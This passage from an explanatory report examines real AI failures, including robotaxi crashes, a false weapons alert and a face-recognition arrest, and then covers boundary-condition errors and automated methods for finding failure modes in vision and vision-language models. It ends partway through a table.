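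Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking force would have built up too slowly. Applying the maximum permitted force at once would have reduced it to roughly 18 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

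The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber also made the Volvo's own safety systems available during automated driving.

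### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that Cruise's car could not have predicted the accident (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). The car detected the first collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

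The Cruise robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian. Only her legs were in view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one, and the car drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Exponent also found that the software was wrong about the car's location, according to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024).

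Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when a person who was just in front of the car has disappeared from view. Requiring the car to stay stopped until it can account for everyone it was tracking could have prevented the dragging, even if the software still misclassified the impact.

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and did not disclose that it had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's licence to operate driverless cars. In November 2023 the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

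### Robotaxis that drive past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The initial stop suggests that the car had recognised the bus. The car wrongly predicted what the bus would do, and put a rule about courtesy ahead of one that protects children.

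Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that stops its software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for school buses. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

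On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils in clear daylight, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The car had stopped correctly and was set to consult a person when unsure, so the decisive error came from the remote assistant. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

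In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story.

Those later incidents show that the problem continued, but the correction may still have made it less frequent. The faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards covers most of a school year. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the first eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, 60% would have come after the correction even though the weekly average fell from 2.5 to 1. NHTSA's total is not public, and Waymo says it has received no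 citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later incidents may also have other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake in January.

Waymo recalled its software again in May 2026 because, as with the school buses, its cars could detect a hazard and still not stop for it. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross could slow down without stopping, the company states in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

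### A bag of crisps and a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a student waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, a program that searches security-camera images for guns, had raised an alert about him. Allen told Griffin (2025) that the officers handcuffed and searched him and found an empty bag of Doritos in his pocket.

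Omnilert's alerts go to trained safety staff, who confirm or cancel them. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and the safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who also received alerts, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officers arrived at 7:23.

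The principal had not noticed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the notification, but only a few were responsible for assessing it.

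The inspector and the company disagree about what the software got wrong. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. The fix depends on the cause. If light on shiny packaging misled the software, more training images of such packaging might help. If the software relies on how a hand is held, it could make the same error with a phone or a wallet. Engineers could test this by filming the same bag in different hand positions and different objects in the same position.

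The student's grandfather suspects that racial bias played a part, since Allen is Black. The inspector concluded that the software showed no bias because it analyzes only objects, not race. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors for people with darker skin, for instance if its training images showed few dark hands holding harmless objects. Checking this would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups.

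The school district retrained its administrators and said it would adopt the inspector's recommendations. These include reviewing how many people receive alerts and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends alerts only to security staff, Griffin reports. In November 2026, four of the students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

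### Why most weapons alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when weapons are rare. Let p be the share of sightings in which a person has a visible weapon, s the share of weapons the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate on people without one. Then

share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A school district's cameras might record 10 million sightings of people, ten of which include a weapon. A detector that catches 90% of weapons and raises a false alarm on one harmless sighting in 100,000 would produce nine real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts (9 / 109) would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

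Human review can make the alerts that reach the police much more reliable. If reviewers cancel 99 of the 100 false alerts and confirm all nine real ones, nine of the ten alerts that reach the police are real. At Kenwood, the principal's call bypassed this review, so officers treated an alert that was very likely false as if someone had confirmed it.

Figures from Baltimore County fit the general pattern. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Omnilert, in its account of a radio interview with the inspector, says reviewers immediately dismissed about 96% of alerts. That figure is not an error rate, because the dismissed alerts included police officers as well as props for school plays, and an alert about an officer's real gun is a correct detection even though the gun poses no threat.

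A stricter alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes a system miss more weapons. Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 (ArcaMax, 2025). An injured survivor has sued the company, arguing that it knew or should have known of the system's limits. The lawsuit cites camera placement, the gun's distance and angle, the lighting and how much of the gun was visible, according to PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*. The company can count the alerts its software raises, but it usually learns of a missed gun only if someone else finds it or fires it.

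### A face-recognition match treated as proof

The same arithmetic applies to face recognition, where software searches a large collection of photographs for faces that resemble one in an image. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million and the collection has 10 million faces, each search returns about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the collection.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match for a poor-quality still from the shop's security video. A detective then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen the theft only on video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

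The software falsely matched a poor image to Williams, and the police arrested him because they treated the line-up as independent confirmation. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video. The contractor who chose him from the line-up compared him with the same video, so her choice added little evidence. An alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record could have contradicted the match.

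In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up held directly after one without independent evidence. The agreement changes what the police may do with a match but doesn't make the software more accurate. Baltimore County's changes similarly concern the handling of alerts.

### What incident records can't show

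Records of accidents and false alarms show that a failure can happen and sometimes how. They seldom show how often, because they rarely include how many times it could have happened. Twelve citations for passing school buses might be many or few, depending on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. A comparison with human drivers would also require the number of stopped buses those drivers encountered. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that illegally passed the bus were not Waymo's, but one morning on one street is too little data to estimate a rate.

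Reporting is also uneven. Waymo's recall report counts 12 citations across its fleet. According to NHTSA's Topka (2025), in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, a letter from the Austin school district cited 19 documented incidents in that city alone. Both counts can be right, since many violations don't lead to a citation. Austin's buses also carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the city may catch more violations than others do. Harms that leave no evidence, such as invented text in a medical transcript after the service has deleted the recording, are even less likely to enter the records.

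Public collections of incidents also favour events that make the news. The AI Incident Database lists four reports for the Cruise crash and links to a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor automatically gathers incidents from news sources, which report a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian but not thousands of cancelled weapons alerts. A rise in the number of entries may therefore reflect more systems in use or more press attention, even if each system fails less often.

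Causes are often disputed, partly because the people who know most about a system may be liable for the damage. Cruise's early communications omitted the most serious part of the crash, and Omnilert and the inspector blame different features of the same image. The NTSB's Tempe investigation is unusually informative because Uber supplied the sensor data and a playback of events. Even so, investigators can't establish which change would have prevented the crash, because they can't repeat it with only the label, the braking rule or the operator's attention altered. Simulated driving tests allow this comparison, although their scenes may differ from real roads.

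## Do failures cluster at boundary conditions?

Many AI failures happen at boundary conditions, which are situations at the edge of what a system can sense or tell apart, of its training data, or of its intended use. For example, Whisper invents text when there is almost nothing to hear, a diffusion model trained on three clusters of numbers generates some numbers that fall between the clusters, and Uber's self-driving software in Tempe kept changing its label for the same woman. Such cases suggest that failures cluster at these boundaries.

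The claim that failures cluster at boundary conditions can mean that a system fails more often near a boundary than elsewhere, or that most of its failures happen there. Experiments with simple, graded pictures support the first meaning. The second doesn't follow from the first, because inputs near a boundary may be rare.

### Five kinds of boundary

| Boundary | Example of an input near it |
|---|---|
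| Between two answers | Two circles that almost touch, when the question is whether they overlap |
| Edge of the training data | A boat on a trailer, for a network that has seen boats almost only on water |
| Limit of sensing | Print smaller than an image patch, or speech that runs past the end of a recording window |
| Presence or absence of a signal | A faint voice in a noisy room |
| Edge of the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work) | A flooded road, for a car designed to drive in ordinary rain |

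An input can be at one boundary and far from another. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain may be at the edge of a classifier's training data but central to its intended use.

The right response also depends on whether the image contains the answer. An image of two circles with a narrow gap between them does, and a better model would answer correctly. If print is too small for the camera to record, no model can read it, and the best response is to say so.

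### Distance to a decision boundary

A simple classifier with two possible answers computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of numbers that describes the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero, and the distance of an input from it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

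where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (2, 1.1). The score is 6 + 4.4 − 10 = 0.4 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 0.08. Moving x by 0.1 straight towards the boundary, to (1.94, 1.02), gives a score of −0.1. The score has changed only slightly, but the answer depends on its sign and flips.

An image contains so many numbers that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 3. If someone changes every value by one brightness step out of 255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9, to −2.9, and the answer flips. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.015.

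The same picture can be close to a decision boundary for an attacker's changes but far from it for ordinary camera noise. A claim that failures happen "near a boundary" therefore needs to specify the kind of change. If any imperceptible change counts, nearly every picture is near a boundary, so being near one doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

### Errors on graded pictures

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so this formula doesn't apply directly to input pixels. But the last step of a language model is linear, and the difference between its scores for two answers is proportional to a distance in its internal representation. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used this difference to study errors. They showed multimodal models pictures that favoured one of two answers by a controlled amount, such as two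 patches with slightly different contrast. They also varied irrelevant details, such as exact positions, so that equally difficult pictures produced different scores.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B made most of its errors when the two options were nearly equal. When it failed on an easier picture, its two scores tended to be close, as if the irrelevant details had pushed the picture just across the boundary. Three other models behaved similarly, with one partial exception.

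A model's boundary can also be in the wrong place. In a task about the sizes of two circles, Qwen was biased against the answer "below". The fitted curve predicts that it would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence favoured neither answer. Many of its errors therefore fall between the true boundary and its own. Errors cluster near both boundaries if the two are close together, but if they are far apart, as in a boat classifier that has learned to detect water, the model can be confidently wrong about a clear picture.

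In the contrast task, the researchers then let a model withdraw its answer unless it estimated at least a 60% chance that the answer was correct. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% for all answers. Almost all the errors were among the withdrawn answers, but 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were correct.

The pattern was weaker in more complex scenes. Kumaran and colleagues asked two models to compare counts or check for objects in computer-generated scenes blurred by varying amounts. A larger score difference still went with higher accuracy. But as the pictures got sharper, the score difference on wrong answers stayed about the same or rose, so the models were no less confident in their errors on clear pictures than on blurred ones. The researchers point out that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so this result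 doesn't refute their theory. It does weaken the idea that errors on clear pictures are mostly near misses.

### Circles that almost touch

In an earlier experiment, part of BlindTest, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether two equal circles touched or overlapped. The distance between the circles ranged from an overlap of a quarter of their diameter to a gap of half their diameter. The models averaged 86.7% accuracy and generally did worse when the circles were touching or close together. They also miscounted the intersections of two lines more often when the lines ran close together.

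Moving shapes apart also improved accuracy in other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% when they overlapped to 100% when they were well separated. In the two small open models that the team examined, a probe of the encoders solved the two-circle and line-intersection tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders therefore captured enough detail to detect the gap, and the errors arose at a later stage.

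However, some BlindTest errors had little to do with spacing. GPT-4o still made mistakes when the gap between two circles was as wide as their radius. On average, the models correctly counted the rows and columns of an empty grid only 34% of the time. Putting a word in each cell raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53%, though this only makes the grid look more like the tables in ordinary documents and doesn't move the lines farther apart. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because of the five-ring Olympic logo, and extra space didn't help.

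Later models do much better on BlindTest. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B lists scores of 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.9% for its own model. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the remaining errors still occur at narrow gaps. Qwen3.5-27B failed almost completely at counting colours in 3D objects, so a near-perfect score on BlindTest doesn't mean a model can count.

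### Pictures that gradually get worse

ImageNet-C approaches a boundary another way, by damaging photographs from ImageNet step by step. Its first version, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the newer ResNets.

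The level of damage at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the type of damage. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops visibly from level 3 for one kind of noise and from level 4 for another. The paper leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object, and errors on those images reflect missing information rather than a failure of the model to use it.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran a similar test on vision-language models in *VLM-RobustBench*, using 49 kinds of image alteration in 133 settings. Most mild alterations did little harm on MMBench, a test of general visual questions. But mild glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Resampling the picture to enlarge it, or warping it, did the most damage, lowering accuracy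 by up to 34 points. A picture that looks almost normal to a person can therefore be close to a boundary for a model.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity predicts difficulty only weakly. However, they compare different kinds of damage and set the severity levels for each kind separately, so their comparison doesn't show that mild glass blur is worse than strong glass blur. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe alterations, but the answer key stayed the same, and flipping the picture may change the correct answer to some questions about position.

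Even a harmful alteration may account for few of a system's errors. The nine models were wrong on about 11.8% of the undamaged pictures and 19.9% of those with mild glass blur. If one picture in ten had this blur and the rest were undamaged, the blurred pictures would account for only about 16% of the errors.

Accuracy can also stay level while a model gets closer to changing its answer. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that damage sometimes left the answer the same but reduced the model's support for it, and sometimes made the model overconfident in a wrong answer. They chose questions on which damage affects the models' predictions, so their test can't show how common either problem is in ordinary use.

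Researchers can test the boundary between the presence and absence of a signal with a method borrowed from eye tests. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes showing a model faint patterns and finding the contrast at which it reports a pattern half the time. Sensitivity is one divided by this threshold, so a threshold of 2% contrast gives a sensitivity of 50. The test needs blank pictures as a control, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem to have sharp vision.

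### Searching for the frontier

A program can search for the point at which a system starts to fail, instead of damaging pictures by fixed amounts. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) calls the set of such points the frontier of behaviours. Its tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system gets one right and the other wrong.

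For handwritten digits, DeepJanus starts from an image that the classifier recognises, copies it and shifts a point on one of the curves that make up the digit. It then calculates a margin for each image in the pair. The margin is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other. If the margins are 0.10 and −0.05, their product is negative, so the pair lies across the frontier, with one image classified correctly and the other misclassified. The program keeps altering pairs to bring the product of their margins down to zero or below. It also favours pairs whose two images are close together, and pairs that differ from those it has already found, so that the search covers the whole frontier.

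The frontier between correct and incorrect behaviour is a problem only where it runs through inputs the system should handle correctly. Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each of two systems, and checked how many of the failing inputs at the frontier were valid.

| System | Failures that were valid inputs, good version | Failures that were valid inputs, poor version |
|---|---|---|
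| Digit classifier (valid if a person read the digit correctly) | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Lane-keeping car in a simulator (valid if the bends met US highway guidelines) | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |

Almost all of the good driving system's failures were on roads that no engineer should build. The good digit classifier was 99.1% accurate on the standard test, yet people could still read about three-quarters of its frontier failures. They were much less sure of their answers than they were for the poor classifier's failures, so people also found many of these digits hard. Only one person judged each image.

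DeepJanus can compare two systems and find failures worth fixing, but it can't show that failures cluster at the frontier, because it searches for them only there.

### Triggering conditions on the road

Riccio and Tonella cite an early edition of ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, as a reason to search for the frontier. The standard covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that can't detect an obstacle in certain lighting. The poor detection is called a functional insufficiency, and the lighting that exposes it is a triggering condition.

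*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers turn this into tests. They define the operational design domain, identify conditions that could expose a weakness, combine each condition with a driving situation and decide what counts as a pass. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, since engineers won't think of every condition in advance. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that can add some conditions engineers missed. It generates layouts in a simulator and flags as "unknown/unsafe" those in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit.

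The point at which a condition becomes dangerous depends on the rest of the scene, so a limit set for one condition alone can be wrong for a particular road. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that a single limit on sensor noise for a driving model was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios.

Triggering conditions also need not be near the edge of the operational design domain. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which are a routine sight on city streets.

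### How many failures lie near a boundary?

Suppose 5% of a system's inputs lie near a boundary and it fails on 30% of them, while it fails on only 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| Inputs | Number | Failure rate | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary | 500 | 30% | 150 | 44% |
| Elsewhere | 9,500 | 2% | 190 | 56% |
| All | 10,000 | 3.4% | 340 | 100% |

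Failures cluster near the boundary, where the failure rate is 15 times as high as elsewhere. Most failures still occur elsewhere, because there are 19 times as many inputs there. Repairing every failure near the boundary would still leave a failure rate of 1.9%.

The share of failures near the boundary can rise even if the failure rate there stays the same. If developers halve the failure rate on ordinary inputs to 1%, that share rises to 61%. The share also depends on how wide a strip counts as "near". A useful claim about clustering therefore states how many inputs lie in the strip as well as how often the system fails on them. None of the experiments above measured this share for a system in everyday use, so they can't establish where most failures occur.

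The 190 failures elsewhere may be harder to catch. If the system reports low confidence near the boundary, an operator can send those 500 inputs to a person for review, but this won't catch confident errors on ordinary inputs. For example, a vision-language model may miscount the people in an ordinary video, or misidentify which way a dog is facing in a clear photograph, without any sign that the input was difficult.

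### Looking only at the edges

Testers often concentrate on edge cases. This is a sensible way to find many failures quickly, but it makes failures seem more concentrated near the boundary than they are. If a team tests the imaginary system above on 900 inputs near the boundary and 100 ordinary ones, it should expect about 270 failures near the boundary and two elsewhere. More than 99% of the failures it finds would then be near the boundary, although the true share is 44%.

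The team can correct for this by weighting each failure rate by how often that kind of input occurs in use. However, two failures in 100 ordinary tests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if the 30% rate near the boundary is exact, boundary inputs could account for anywhere from 18% to 87% of all failures. Narrowing that range requires many more tests on ordinary inputs, most of which the system will pass.

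An investigator can also usually find something extreme about a photograph after seeing the failure, if they check enough properties, such as brightness, crowding, tilt and distance. Suppose there are 20 independent properties, and each photograph has a 5% chance of being extreme in each one. Then 64% of all photographs are extreme in at least one way (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an investigator could attribute most failures to a boundary condition even if the failures occurred at random.

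To avoid this, researchers can define the boundary and its width before seeing any results, then apply the same definition to inputs the system got right. If 64% of the failures are at a boundary and so are 64% of the correct answers, the failures don't cluster there.

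## Methods for finding failure modes

Testers have to think of a condition before they can check whether a model fails more often under it. Automated methods can suggest conditions to check. Some examine the errors a model has already made on labelled data, while others write new questions or build new scenes to provoke errors. New inputs can cover conditions that the existing data lack, but they have no labels, so the method also needs a way to work out the right answers.

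### Grouping errors in labelled pictures

Slice discovery searches labelled pictures for describable groups on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the task into three steps: embed, slice and describe. Suppose a bird detector has learned to rely on the sky, so it often reports birds in pictures of empty sky. In the first step, CLIP converts every picture into a vector, with similar pictures close together.

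The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the pictures as coming from several groups. Each group has its own typical vectors, true labels and predictions. For a picture with vector z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the weight of group j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The program adds up these weights over the groups, then adjusts the groups to make the sums as large as possible across all the pictures. If γ is zero, the groups depend only on appearance, and empty skies that the detector got right end up in the same groups as those it got wrong. A larger γ separates them. If γ is too large, appearance has little effect, and a group may contain unrelated pictures that share a label and a prediction.

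In the third step, Domino averages the vectors in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which removes what is typical of that class. It then compares the result with CLIP's vectors for thousands of phrases and returns the best match, such as "sky".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, their method for finding groups of data on which a classifier does badly, on 1,235 cases where the group was already known. Some groups were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. Others lacked a misleading cue, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, the name it ranked first for the group was correct 35–41% of the time, depending on the kind of group.

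Domino misses nearly two-thirds of known weaknesses, so it can't show that a model has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it could give users "a false sense of security". It also can't separate pictures that CLIP confuses, so it would probably miss a failure that depends on which way an animal faces.

### Can people use the groups?

Most early evaluations checked whether the pictures in a group had something in common, but not whether the model failed on other pictures of that kind. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* describes an experiment that checked both. The researchers showed 15 people 40 groups of pictures and asked them to describe where an object detector fails. The groups came from Domino, a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the detector's errors.

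This produced 180 descriptions. To test a description such as "stop signs in snow", the researchers used CLIP to search for matching pictures and confirmed up to 40 of them by eye. They compared the detector's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on 100 typical pictures of stop signs. They counted a description as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

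People gave correct descriptions more often with the two tools than with random errors. However, the number of pictures in a group that matched a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, suppose a detector misses 10% of stop signs in any weather, and 300 of 1,000 test pictures show snow. It will miss about 30 signs in snow. If a tool groups 20 of these together, every picture matches the description "stop signs in snow", even though the detector misses signs just as often in other weather.

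Different people also often described the same group differently. A description is therefore a guess until someone tests it on other pictures, including ones the model gets right.

### Sentences that an encoder confuses

If an image generator draws the same picture for two sentences with different meanings, the picture is wrong for at least one of them. A program can therefore find errors without labels by looking for such pairs. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a system based on this principle. Many generators at the time used CLIP to encode the prompt, so MultiMon compares CLIP's text vectors instead of generating the pictures, which would take far more computation.

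MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings among those that a separate text encoder gives a similarity below 0.7. A typical pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". MultiMon then prompts GPT-4 to describe general patterns in the pairs, such as ignoring quantifiers, and to write new pairs for each pattern. If a pattern is vague or wrong, many of the new pairs should have clearly different CLIP embeddings.

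GPT-4 named 14 patterns, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88, the level at which generated pictures tended to look alike. A manual check of pictures from five generators found errors for 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

When Tong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for patterns without giving it any pairs, its answer included only two of the 14. Most of the findings therefore came from the search through real sentences rather than from anything about CLIP's weaknesses in GPT-4's training data. *Eyes Wide Shut?* later used the same idea to find photographs that CLIP confuses.

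MultiMon can't detect a difference in meaning that neither encoder captures. It also tests only how a system encodes the prompt, so it can't find errors that arise during generation, such as extra fingers.

### Building scenes from a list of conditions

Revelio, the program for which Chaudhary and colleagues wrote the failure-rate formula, creates scenes that a collection of photographs may lack, such as a cyclist beside a barrier in the rain. A person first lists the concepts to combine. The driving list has 30, including pedestrians, barriers, traffic lights and kinds of weather, and the indoor list has 33, mostly household hazards in a kitchen with a small child. A driving simulator renders the road scenes, and an image generator creates the kitchen scenes.

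The model then answers a multiple-choice question about each picture. For a road scene, the options are making an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. For a kitchen scene, the question might be whether the child could get cut. A set of rules determines the right answer from the concepts in the scene.

Thirty concepts have about a billion possible combinations, though many are physically impossible. Chaudhary and colleagues allowed each search 1,000 answers from the model, enough to try 200 combinations five times each. They compared random choice with two guided searches.

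Beam search starts with single concepts, keeps the five best candidates, adds one more concept to each in every possible way, and repeats this for combinations of up to five concepts. It chooses candidates one at a time by the score

score(C) = f(C) − λ × max |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

Here f(C) is the measured failure rate of combination C. The fraction is the number of concepts C shares with an already chosen combination C′, divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. The maximum is over all combinations chosen so far at that level, and λ sets the penalty for overlap.

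Suppose the search has already chosen "cyclist, rain, barrier" and λ is 0.5. "Cyclist, rain, cone" shares two of the four distinct concepts across the two combinations, so a failure rate of 80% gives it a score of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. "Pedestrian, fog, debris" shares none, so a failure rate of 60% gives it a score of 0.60, and the search ranks it higher. Without the penalty, the search could use its budget on variations of one failure.

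The other guided search uses half its budget on beam search and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the failure rate of untested combinations and how uncertain each prediction is. The search then uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of failure rates from the model, tests a combination with a high rate in that draw, updates the model and repeats. Uncertain combinations sometimes get a high rate in a draw, so the search also tests some that don't have high predicted failure rates.

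The Gaussian process measures the similarity of two combinations by the number of concepts they share. This makes its predictions a weighted sum of the concepts present, so it can't predict that two harmless conditions become dangerous together. Chaudhary and colleagues say the model must capture complex non-linear effects, which this measure doesn't allow. A more flexible version found only about half as many failure modes in driving, possibly because 200 tested combinations are too few to learn the effects of 435 possible pairs.

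The table shows the share of tested combinations that reached the 60% threshold. The last two columns show the average failure rate when the team retested ten of the worst candidates from each search, with 20 samples per candidate. Gemini 3 Flash used its medium thinking level.

| Task and model | Random | Beam | Gaussian process | Retest, beam | Retest, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
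| Driving, Gemini 3 Flash | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| Driving, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Driving, Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Indoor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 2.2% | 74.5% |
| Indoor, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 33.5% | 42.0% |

Guided search clearly found more candidate failures than random choice. Nearly all of the driving candidates were confirmed on retesting, but many of the indoor ones were not. Across eight model settings and two guided searches, the average confirmation rate for indoor candidates was below 60% in 14 of the 16 combinations.

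### Why findings shrink on retesting

Five samples are enough to spot a severe failure but not to confirm one. The one-in-six chance that a combination with a true failure rate of 30% reaches the threshold is the probability of at least three failures in five trials:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The table gives the chance of reaching the 60% threshold for other failure rates and sample sizes.

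| True failure rate | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
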